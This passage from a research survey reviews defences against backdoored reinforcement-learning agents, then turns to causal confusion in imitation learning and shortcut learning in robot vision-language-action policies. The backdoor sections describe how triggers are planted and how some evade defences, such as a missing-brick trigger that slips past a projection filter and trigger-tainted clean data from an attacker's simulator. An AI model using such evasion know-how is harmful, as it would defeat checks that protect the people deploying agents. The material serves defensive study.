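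Bharti and colleagues report that the filter performed well in the Atari games Boxing and Breakout. Two groups that retested it in 2026 got very different results in Breakout. In one test, the trojaned agent scored 445 on clean frames without the filter. With the filter, it scored only 212 on clean frames and 221 on triggered ones. In the other test, where games stopped after 550 steps, the filter lowered the clean score only from 22.9 to 21.5, and the agent scored the same with the trigger present.

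The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference. For its timing comparison, the first group prepared the filter on 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. These can supply at most 20,000 directions, and probably far fewer useful ones, because consecutive frames look alike. The second group used 12,000 steps, but its shorter games contained less variety.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) adapts the filter to programs that manage mobile phone networks and adds a detection step before the projection. If only suspicious observations go through the filter, ordinary ones should lose less detail.

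### A missing brick in Breakout

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested the filter on a trigger that breaks its main assumption. They trained a Breakout agent the way *TrojDRL*'s strong attacker does, but used a missing brick in the wall as the trigger instead of a square in the corner. The screen could in principle show this gap, but the game's mechanics make that practically impossible.

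The filter erased the square and restored the agent's score. It brought no improvement with the missing brick, however many clean samples the researchers used. They also used 32,768 samples to test different sizes of the safe subspace. A subspace of 20,000 dimensions was enough to preserve normal play and block the square, but no size they tried, up to 28,000, reliably blocked the missing brick.

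The filter misses the three-pixel trigger because it looks like a missing brick. Bricks disappear all the time in clean play, so the safe subspace has to include that kind of change. The filter checks whether an observation is a mixture of familiar patterns, and a missing brick is a familiar pattern even if it could never occur at that point in a game. The theorem excludes such triggers, so the result doesn't contradict it, but an attacker who knows about the filter can choose one. The test covers only one such trigger in one game, though the square was a useful control because it showed that the filter was working.

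Vyas and colleagues also found the filter slow. It ran for several days, longer than the agent's training.

### Predicting what the agent should see

Anyone who had seen the previous frame would notice that a brick had vanished without being hit. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, had already proposed a defence that uses this kind of information. They trained a network on 50,000 steps of clean experience to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the observed state differs too much from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction instead.

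A small prediction error can still change the agent's action, so the training penalizes two errors at once:

‖actual state − predicted state‖ + ‖actual action − action on the predicted state‖

In continuous control tasks, an undefended agent kept 57.6% of its normal reward when a trigger lasted one step, while a defended agent kept 101.7%. With triggers in two consecutive steps, the undefended agent kept 4.7% and the defended agent kept 95.5%. Without the second penalty, the defended agent kept only 15.0% in the two-step test.

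A longer attack would be harder to resist, because the network would have to base each prediction on the last and its errors would accumulate. Images are also difficult, because one missing brick changes few pixels. For images, the researchers suggest comparing the actions the agent would take in the two states.

### Unusual activity inside the network

Vyas and colleagues' own alternative examines the policy network's activations, the outputs of its neurons, instead of the observation. They reasoned that even a well-hidden trigger has to change something inside the network to change the action. They tested the idea on a gridworld agent with a lava-cross trigger like the one in the TrojAI contests, but not on Breakout.

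The detector records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron. The ranges that worked best ran from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In a new episode, the detector counts the activations outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. It caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it, for an F1 score of 0.94. The detector needs little enough computation to run alongside the agent, and an alarm could hand control to a person.

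These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers compared nine sets of ranges at 80 alarm thresholds, and picking the best combination requires triggered episodes, which a real defender wouldn't have. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 33 false alarms for every real one. The paper also doesn't report how a clean agent's neurons respond to the same cross, so some of the unusual activity may come from seeing a rare arrangement of lava rather than from the trojan.

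### Drift in the agent's actions

The activation detector needs access to the network's insides, which a seller may not provide. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, use only the probabilities that the policy gives to each action. From clean runs, they calculate the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each action's probability. They then score every step by how far the current probabilities pₖ are from normal:

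drift = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

With four actions, the average clean step has a drift of 2. Suppose each action's probability has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If a trigger raises one action's probability to 0.95 and the other three share the rest, the drift is about 33.

BehaviorGuard scores a whole run by combining the average drift with the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean play. Its alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so it should wrongly flag about 5% of them. It can also correct actions during a run. After five consecutive steps of high drift, it starts replacing each action with probability ½, using a reference action instead, and continues until the drift subsides.

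The researchers tested it on *TrojDRL*'s attack in Atari games, on opponents whose moves are the trigger, and on cooperating teams. The Atari results are game scores and the rest are win rates:

| Setting | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
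| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Team, QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| Team, COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, did better than BehaviorGuard in Breakout and Space Invaders. BehaviorGuard did better against an attack that keeps its training rewards within the normal range. On a scale where 0 is no recovery and 1 is full recovery, it averaged 1.09, compared with 0.72 for SHINE and 0.64 for BIRD. It also did better against a patch that moved around the four corners of the screen over four steps.

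It is also fast. Collecting the clean baseline took 19 minutes, and running 1,000 episodes then took 16 minutes instead of the usual 14. In the same comparison, the projection filter took 56 minutes to prepare and 77 minutes to run.

These results are surprising because the reference actions are a fixed list of the agent's most common action at each time step in clean play. At step 120 of Breakout, for example, the list gives the same move wherever the ball is. This should help only if games unfold in much the same way each time, yet the Breakout agent scored higher with the trigger and BehaviorGuard than with neither. Yu and colleagues attribute scores above the clean level to "regularization effects" without investigating further. A test with more varied starting positions would show how much the method depends on games unfolding alike.

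Yu and colleagues say that trojaned policies drift even when no trigger is present, but a defender could measure this drift only against a policy known to be clean, because a baseline from the suspect agent would already include it. The paper doesn't make clear which kind of baseline the defender is supposed to have. The researchers acknowledge that a new opponent or an updated policy may require a new baseline, and they leave attackers who deliberately keep drift low to future work.

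### Flagging single steps by their uncertainty

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a method for defenders who can see the agent's actions but not their probabilities. It looks for combinations of observation and action that are unlike anything in clean play. A recurrent network turns the episode so far into a list of numbers, h. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction, then compares h with a set of reference points learned from 20,000 clean episodes.

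The model learns to predict the episode's reward, but PolicyGuard uses only its uncertainty. With a single reference point at distance r from h, and leaving out a smaller correction term, the uncertainty is

1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It is 0 at the reference point, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. A triggered step should score high because the agent does something it wouldn't normally do in that situation.

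The model needs complete episodes as input, but a defender has to judge each step before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the episode so far to the later parts of recorded episodes. It calculates the uncertainty for each combination and averages the middle half of the results. Accuracy was highest with at least 64 of these later parts.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games with small patches as triggers, and on four contests where the opponent's moves were the trigger. Its average ROC-AUC for telling triggered steps from ordinary ones was 0.856 in the Atari games and 0.859 in the contests. STRIP, a method from image classification, reached 0.900 in the Atari games, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. The tests used only the first four steps after the trigger. The agents usually failed only after at least seven bad steps in the Atari games and 10 in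 the contests, so an early alarm would leave time to intervene.

PolicyGuard also worked when the trojan was an ordinary if-statement that switched to a separate losing policy. Its ROC-AUC was 0.868 in the Atari games and 0.878 in the contests, while STRIP, PolicyCleanse and a version of Neural Cleanse all scored about 0.5. A seller who offers access to an agent but not its code could easily use such a switch.

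The main practical problem is false alarms. Against an attack that keeps rewards within the normal range, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary steps. It doesn't choose a replacement action, so its user would need a response that is safe to carry out on about a tenth of ordinary steps. PolicyGuard's latency was about 9% lower than SHINE's.

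Guo and Huang also prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than ordinary ones, but the proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points, which is most of what it needs to show. Their tests against attackers who know the defence are more informative. In two contests, they tried to train a trojan to use losing actions that the model would treat as ordinary. The agent didn't learn the trojan until more than 40% of the training data was poisoned, and then it played noticeably worse without the trigger and its uncertainty rose.

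### Planning around a trigger

PolicyGuard detects steps that look wrong but doesn't determine what the agent should do instead. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search in a simulator to find a better action. The search builds a tree of possible moves, simulates what follows from them and explores further the branches that look most promising. The only information it needs about the agent is its observations, actions and rewards.

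The defender first runs the search before deployment, to find opponent moves that make the agent fail. As in PolicyCleanse, a move scores higher when the agent gets less reward. A humanoid opponent can move in infinitely many ways, so the search divides the possible actions into regions, each containing the actions closest to one it has already tried. It then samples either from all possible actions or from the region around the best action so far.

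Plan2Cleanse found a trigger from 99.7% of random starts with humanoids and 94.6% with ants. PolicyCleanse managed about 60% in both when limited to the same 1,000 episodes. With ants, random moves did almost as well as PolicyCleanse, at 58.6%, so those triggers were fairly easy to find by chance. In a simulated mobile network, where the least responsive trojans rarely reacted to their triggers, Plan2Cleanse had a success rate of 73.5%, compared with 12.1% for PolicyCleanse. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents.

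Once the agent is in use, the planner starts only when the opponent's action falls in a region that the search marked as dangerous, so any trigger that the search missed will still work. The planner simulates several short futures from the current state, in which the agent follows its own policy with some random noise in the first few steps. The agent then takes the first action of the future with the highest return.

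To find a trigger patch in an Atari game, the method divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over one at a time. If painting over the same square repeatedly changes the agent's action, that square probably contains the trigger. This requires frames that contain the trigger, so the defender can't use the method to find it before an attack begins.

With the trigger present, planning raised the trojaned humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, above a clean agent's 47.0%. But planning can improve any agent, and the clean one had no planner, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the trojan. With ants, the planner reached a win rate of only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for agents repaired by PolicyCleanse. In Pong, where each game ended after the first point, planning raised the average result from 0.03 to 0.95 out of 1. In the shortened Breakout games, it raised the score from 16.3 to 20.5,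 compared with 22.9 without the trigger.

Each correction takes about 2,000 simulated steps for a humanoid or an ant, 1,000 in Pong and 600 in Breakout. The mobile network needs only 50 steps, which took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, well within the second or less such a controller has to respond. Chen and colleagues don't give a time for the humanoid, which needs far more simulation, and a real robot would have less time to react.

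### Choosing a defence by what the defender has

| Defence | Clean data in the tests | Access to the agent | Simulator while running | Response to a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection filter | About 12,000 to 33,000 observations | Observations going in | No | Cleans every observation |
| Activation detector | 10,000 episodes | Neuron activations | No | Raises an alarm |
| BehaviorGuard | 1,000 episodes | Action probabilities | No | Replaces some actions |
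| PolicyGuard | 20,000 episodes | Observations and actions | No | Raises an alarm |
| Plan2Cleanse | None | Observations, actions and rewards | Yes | Plans a new action |

Plan2Cleanse needs no recorded clean data, but it does need a fast simulator that can start from the agent's current situation, which is often harder to get. The other four defences depend on the clean data being free of the trigger. A buyer who records that data in a simulator supplied by the attacker could record the trigger too, and the defence would then learn to treat it as normal.

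It is also unclear whether the 2026 defences can stop the kind of trigger that got past the projection filter, such as the missing brick in Breakout. Their Atari tests used patches drawn on the screen, and the triggers made of ordinary events were opponents' moves in competitive games. BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard might well catch the missing brick, since they respond to what the agent does rather than to how the screen looks, but neither paper tests this.

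## Causal confusion in copied policies, from a dashboard brake light to language-guided robots

Most of the policies in this section are trained by imitation learning, which means they copy demonstrations instead of learning from reward. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict which action an expert took after each observation. The results are still relevant to reward-trained agents, because both kinds of policy map observations to actions and can depend on the same kinds of cue. Copied policies also help test the popular idea that reward-trained agents will not confuse a correlation with a cause, because they act and see the results.

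### A light that comes on after braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. One version receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A second version receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first learns to brake only when the light is on and drives badly, while the second drives well. The extra information makes the driving worse because the network treats an effect of braking as its cause.

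Suppose a driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time, and the dashboard brake light turns on and off one frame after the driver presses and releases the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it ends. That is 20 errors in 1,000 frames, so the rule is 98% accurate. It would do equally well on a second recording of the same driver. But when a network that has learned this rule drives the car, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it never starts braking.

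De Haan and colleagues use the dashboard brake light as an illustration and did not test it. The closest test they cite is by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 versus 269). It also averaged more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), although these counts varied widely between runs.

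### The previous action, drawn on the frame

To study the problem in a controlled setting, de Haan and colleagues gave networks the expert's previous action as an input. In three Atari games (Pong, the racing game Enduro and the driving game UpNDown), they drew the action as a small white number in the lower left corner of the frame. In two simpler tasks, MountainCar and a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, they added it to the list of numbers the network receives. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

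Networks given the previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of networks without it or never matched it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations better but scored lower when they played.

The drawn number is sometimes wrong, unlike the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to Atari frames. It shows the previous action, which is often the correct next one because experts tend to repeat actions. Once the copied policy is playing, the number shows the policy's own last action, so a policy that relies on it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a similar fault in sequence models that choose actions by predicting what comes next. Such a model treats its own past actions as evidence about the task, as if an expert had chosen them.

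Better statistics on the recordings would not identify the real causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each feature carries about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which is not a cause, carried 0.654. A standard test for causes checks whether a feature still adds information once the previous state and action are known. By that measure, all three features carried less than 0.03 bits, because the past almost completely determines the present state. The test would therefore identify none of them as a cause.

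### One network for every possible set of causes

The repair starts by training a policy for every possible answer. If an observation has n features, each of them either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues write a graph as a list G of ones and zeros, one per feature, and train a single network to represent all the policies:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

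The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, which sets every feature outside the graph to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose true value is zero. During training, each example comes with a randomly chosen graph, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the features that remain.

The next step is to find the right graph, which de Haan and colleagues call targeted intervention. One version runs the policies and records their returns:

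1. Give every feature a weight of 0, so that all graphs are equally likely.
2. Draw a graph with probability proportional to exp(w·G), where w is the list of weights. Run its policy for one episode and record the return.
3. Use linear regression on all the episodes so far to estimate how much each feature adds to the return, and make these estimates the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the most probable graph.

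Take a driver with two features, a pedestrian in the road and the brake light, and suppose the four policies earn these returns:

| Graph (pedestrian, light) | What the policy does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Never brakes, the most common choice in the recordings | 2 |
| (1, 0) | Brakes for pedestrians | 10 |
| (0, 1) | Waits for the light, so never brakes | 2 |
| (1, 1) | Relies mostly on the light and sometimes brakes for pedestrians | 4 |

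After one episode with each graph, the weight for the pedestrian is the average return with that feature minus the average without it, (10 + 4)/2 − (2 + 2)/2 = 5. The same calculation for the light gives (2 + 4)/2 − (2 + 10)/2 = −3. The search will now choose the graph (1, 0) about 95% of the time.

Trying all four policies would be just as easy with two features, but 30 features give about a billion graphs and still only 30 weights to estimate. This shortcut relies on each feature adding a fixed amount to the return, so the search could miss two features that are useful only in combination.

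The other version runs a mixture of the policies to collect states, then asks the expert what they would do in the states where the policies disagree most. In the example, a good question is whether to brake when the light is on and the road is empty. The answer shows whether the pedestrian policy or the light policy is right, without anyone having to drive into danger.

### How well the repair worked

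Running the policies identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. Images needed an extra step, because a single pixel is rarely a meaningful feature. De Haan and colleagues trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible, and searched for causes among those numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the repaired policies matched policies trained on compressed frames without the drawn action, and in Enduro they improved clearly. Compression itself lowered the scores somewhat.

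They also checked what the search had discarded in Pong. When they randomized the numbers marked as irrelevant and redrew the frame, the ball and paddles stayed the same while the drawn digit changed or became unreadable. This is good evidence that the search had found the intended causes, at least in this game.

Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for instance, a policy could agree with the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

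Both versions need either an expert who answers questions or a reward, while behavioural cloning needs neither. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead varied each episode's starting state and used the results to decide which features to mask. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a true cause of the expert's actions, but they tested it only on two small control tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

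*ReCCoVER* (2022) applies the idea to reward-trained agents. It learns a policy for each subset of features and runs these policies in altered environments. If a policy that ignores some feature succeeds where the original agent fails, the agent was probably wrong to rely on that feature.

### Rewarding an agent for disproving its model

De Haan and colleagues look for the causes of an expert's actions, while Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, look for the causes of events in the environment. To do this, they reward an agent for finding evidence against its current model.

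Their gridworld contains food, which restores health, and keys, which open chests. Only the chests give a reward. In two of the three maps, the agent usually has a key by the time it reaches the food. The display sometimes shows food where there is none, so seeing food does not reliably predict a rise in health. A model that predicts each feature from the features one step earlier therefore attributes part of the rise in health to the key. To correct the model, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without a key.

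Volodin and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding such experiments. The first tests a single link. If the model says that feature i raises feature j, the agent earns

R = fᵢ − fⱼ

so for the link from keys to health, it earns most by holding keys while its health is poor. The second method rewards the agent for setting a chosen feature to a chosen value while keeping the rest much as before. The third pays the agent the model's prediction error, which sends it wherever the model is most wrong.

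On the map with a random layout, a random policy was enough to learn the correct model. On the other two maps, random policies and policies trained on the ordinary reward rarely produced it, while the experiments produced it more often. Rewarding prediction error worked best on the fixed map, because the other two methods first had to pick the right link or feature to test. The researchers designed the features by hand and measured whether the model was correct, not whether it helped the agent act better.

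### Whether acting cures causal confusion

Volodin and colleagues' agents acted in their environment and still ended up with false models, which seems to contradict a theoretical argument. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own experience already estimates causal effects. Correlations between actions and rewards mislead when an unobserved factor influences both. For example, an injury may make a hockey player less likely to shoot and less likely to score from a shot. A coach who doesn't know about the injury will misjudge the value of shooting, but the player can take it into account. An agent that chooses its own actions is in the player's position, since it has access to everything its choices depend on. Therefore

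P(reward | action, observation) = P(reward | do(action), observation)

where "do" means setting the action from outside, as in the definition of policy confounding. The equation can fail when an agent learns from recordings of someone who saw more than it does.

This argument is sound, but it concerns the effect of an action given the whole observation, while causal confusion concerns which part of the observation the policy uses. In the two-door room where the lamp is always over the prize, an agent can correctly learn that opening the door with both the lamp and the sliver wins the prize. This causal effect doesn't determine which door the agent will open once the lamp moves. The brake-light driver also sees everything the human driver saw.

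Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found that agents that learn by acting still develop causal confusion if they explore too little, even when their algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to learn to act nearly optimally. That guarantee covers the return in the training environment, where relying on a cue can work as well as relying on the cause. They proposed an exploration method that tests causal hypotheses, and it avoided confusion better than earlier methods.

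Acting helps an agent correct causal confusion when its actions can separate the cue from the cause. If a reward-trained driving agent waits for the brake light before braking, it will soon hit something, and the penalty will discourage waiting. The CoinRun agent never corrected its mistake in training, because nothing it did could move the coin away from the wall. In policy confounding, the agent's own habitual behavior creates the misleading correlation.

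De Haan and colleagues report one result that fits the optimistic view. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy by letting it act and comparing its behaviour with the demonstrations. In Hopper, GAIL did equally well with and without the previous action in its input, but it needed about 1,500 episodes. In the Atari games, it never did better than chance.

Agents do not strictly need to act during training either. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes agents that learned only by imitating an expert who experimented before pursuing a goal. When they could act at test time, they ran experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. These agents had copied a strategy for finding causes, and recordings of an ordinary driver would not contain such a strategy. For agents that must learn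 from fixed recordings, *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) suggests making more use of the rare cases already in the data, which in the driving example would be the 20 frames where the light and the pedal do not match.

### Robots that act on the scene and ignore the instruction

The most active research on copied shortcuts now concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to copy robot demonstrations. If every demonstration in one kitchen shows the robot picking up a can, the network can predict the action from the kitchen alone, so training does little to make it use the instruction.

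*APT* (2026) puts a number on how little. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The most that the instruction can improve the prediction of the action is

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a scene appears with one of two instructions 99% of the time, this uncertainty is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if both are equally likely. A policy that ignores language can therefore come within 0.08 bits of the best possible training loss. *APT* adds that training drifts towards this policy because it is simpler. That is plausible but does not follow from the inequality.

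A language-guided robot policy can score well on ordinary tests while ignoring its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that VLAs kept high success rates after the researchers removed the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that received "fdsgfdsgsd" as its instruction and still put the salad dressing in the basket, as it had in training.

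*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) used a stricter test, keeping the scene the same but changing the instruction to ask for another object in view. All the policies still reached for the original object most of the time. The new instruction changed the network's intermediate predictions, so the network had processed it, but the change was too weak to redirect the arm. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the policy OpenVLA-OFT ignores instructions when the layout of the scene predicts the task.

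*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite fault in some policies, a shortcut in which the instruction selects a familiar movement even if the object is no longer where it was in training. Making a policy depend more on language could therefore replace one shortcut with another.

### Why robot datasets encourage shortcuts

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace the problem to how researchers assemble robot data. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, has over a million episodes, but it combines many smaller datasets that different laboratories recorded with their own robots, cameras and tasks. When Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The two tasks come from different datasets within the collection, so the policies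 had probably linked the look of the scene to the wrong dataset.

A formula shows how such a link arises. Take two datasets that share no tasks and no camera views, and suppose that tasks and views are independent within each. The strength of the correlation between task and view in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (D + 4)

where D is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and views within the two datasets. If each has one task and one view, D is 0 and the correlation is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, D is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. It doesn't reach zero, because the view still reveals which dataset an episode came from. Removing it entirely requires datasets that overlap.

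Experiments supported this. Xing and colleagues trained the vision-language-action model π0 on a real robot arm, always filming one object from one viewpoint and a second object from another. They then asked for each object from the other viewpoint. People scored to what extent the robot performed the task paired with that viewpoint in training, from 0 for never to 1 for always. The score was 0.6, and the robot succeeded at the requested task in 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints, the score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint instead helped somewhat less, with a score of 0.15 and 55% success.

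More varied training data can also make a policy generalize worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints in a simulated dataset from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, success on the unfamiliar combinations fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

### Crossing instructions with cues

The real-robot experiment is a crossing test, the kind of intervention test from the first section that swaps cues between tasks. Gerigk and colleagues also ran a crossing test on six VLAs in LIBERO. Each model learned two tasks with bowls in different places, each with its own camera view. They calculated the shortcut rate by counting the crossed trials in which the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl that matched the view.

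They also tested a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, an extra network tries to identify the task from the model's image features. Its training signal reaches the image-processing layers with the sign reversed, so those layers change in ways that make the task harder to identify. The table shows average percentages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing:

| Model | Shortcut rate, crossed pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Success, familiar pairs |
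|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 34 → 66 |

Before scrubbing, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA almost always followed the camera view. SmolVLA never did, though it failed 90% of its crossed trials in other ways. All the models learned from the same demonstrations, so the dataset cannot be the whole explanation for the shortcuts. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and text was enough to produce them.

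Despite its name, scrubbing leaves the cue in the image features, and Gerigk and colleagues could still identify the task from them after training. They think scrubbing works because the features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a more stable signal. Penalizing π0 for attending to the image, a more direct method, left it with a shortcut rate of 68%.

On a real two-armed robot, the cue was a combination of cup colour and a blue towel in the background. Scrubbing cut SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate from 100% to 0 and raised its success on crossed pairs from 0 to 100%, though this was a single training run. The results for π0.5 were less reliable, as one of its three runs in LIBERO still had a shortcut rate of about 90% after scrubbing. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of scrubbing for each model partly by its results on crossed pairs, so a developer who doesn't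 know the cue may get worse results. Every test used only two tasks at a time.

### Predicting a future that leaves out the camera

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DILL, a method meant to keep the cue out of the information the policy acts on. DILL first trains two networks on short robot videos. One learns to summarize a clip the same way when the camera angle, lighting or background changes, and the other learns to summarize different clips the same way when they share those conditions. A penalty discourages overlap between the two summaries. The policy then learns to predict the first kind of summary for the next moments of the task. It chooses its movements from that prediction and from a description of the present scene that has been trained to leave out what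 the second kind of summary captures.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger crossing test in LIBERO, with five tasks filmed from the left and five from the right. They compared DILL with simpler versions of the same model:

| Version | Shortcut rate, crossed pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Success, familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying | 73% | 0% | 68% |
| Copying with DILL's altered videos as extra data | 69% | 2% | 82% |
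| Predicting ordinary video summaries | 65% | 0% | 76% |
| DILL without prediction | 3% | 62% | 50% |
| Full DILL | 5% | 58% | 66% |

The extra data reduced reliance on the shortcut only slightly, as did predicting the future with summaries that still contained the camera view. DILL without prediction followed the view as rarely as the full version, so most of DILL's improvement on the shortcut seems to come from separating the task from viewing conditions. Prediction mainly improved performance on familiar pairs.

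Results on the real robot were similar. When Kim and colleagues swapped the pairings of target colour and viewpoint, a robot trained by ordinary copying followed the misleading cue in 47.2% of trials and carried out the instruction in 29.7%. With full DILL, the robot carried out the instruction in 80.2% of trials and never followed the cue. A version trained on summaries of the present instead of the future also avoided the shortcut, and carried out the instruction in 83.3%.

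DILL also helped with variations missing from its altered videos. When the researchers added cast shadows, moving backgrounds or foreground clutter, the real robot succeeded in 82% of trials with DILL and 64% with ordinary copying. But Kim and colleagues designed DILL for visual conditions, and they note that other cues, such as the robot's starting position, the arrangement of objects or the wording of instructions, could still mislead a policy. A policy that always ignores the background may also lose information that some tasks require.

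## Training on counterfactual observations, from driving scenes to robot arms

A developer who can't ask an expert which features matter, or redesign the training levels by hand, can add counterfactual observations to the training data until the spurious cue stops predicting anything. These observations show what the agent would have seen if one feature had been different. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach on simulated driving and robot-arm tasks.

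The main example is a self-driving car that has met heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic don't affect each other. Brightness depends on the sun and traffic depends on human activity, and these two causes normally vary together. They are the confounder, and the car doesn't observe them. A car that has learned to expect empty roads in the dark may drive badly when a special event fills the roads at night.

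### A decision process with a hidden cause

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state depends on the current state s and the action a. Ding and colleagues add a confounder c, drawn at each step from a distribution P_c, which can influence every part of the next state:

sᵢ′ ~ Pᵢ(· | s, a, c)

Here sᵢ′ is one part of the next state, such as brightness or traffic density. The policy sees s but not c, and the reward depends on c only through the state. They call this a state-confounded Markov decision process. A policy is robust if it does well under the worst confounder distribution within a distance σ of the one in training:

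maximize over π: the lowest expected return for any P within σ of P_c

Earlier methods for robust reinforcement learning also prepare for a worst case, but they usually allow small changes to the state or the transition probabilities, regardless of what causes them. For a car, that might mean slightly wrong distance readings. A dark road with a lot of human activity differs too much from the training data to be covered by such small changes. Allowing changes large enough to cover it would also allow many impossible scenes, and the policy would become too cautious. Changing the confounder instead produces plausible scenes, including the busy road at night.

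Ding and colleagues proved with an example that this difference can matter. The state has two parts, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step when they match and 0 when they don't. The agent starts in (0, 0) and makes one choice, which sets the second part, while the confounder sets the first. The state then stays the same for the remaining T − 1 steps. The confounder is always 0 in training, so choosing 0 looks best, even when the agent prepares for small changes in the transition probabilities. If the confounder becomes 1, choosing 0 earns a total reward of only 1, from the first step. Choosing by coin toss earns 1 + (T − 1)/2 on average whatever the confounder's value, which is 51 when T is 101.

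The example shows that an agent can be robust to noise but not to a shift in a hidden cause. But the coin-tosser succeeds by hedging, since its observation doesn't reveal the confounder, and it hasn't learned to distinguish spurious cues from causes.

### Swapping one part of a state

The worst case is hard to calculate when nobody knows the confounder or its effects, so Ding and colleagues approximate it. Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and favours varied actions. For each batch of stored steps, it does the following:

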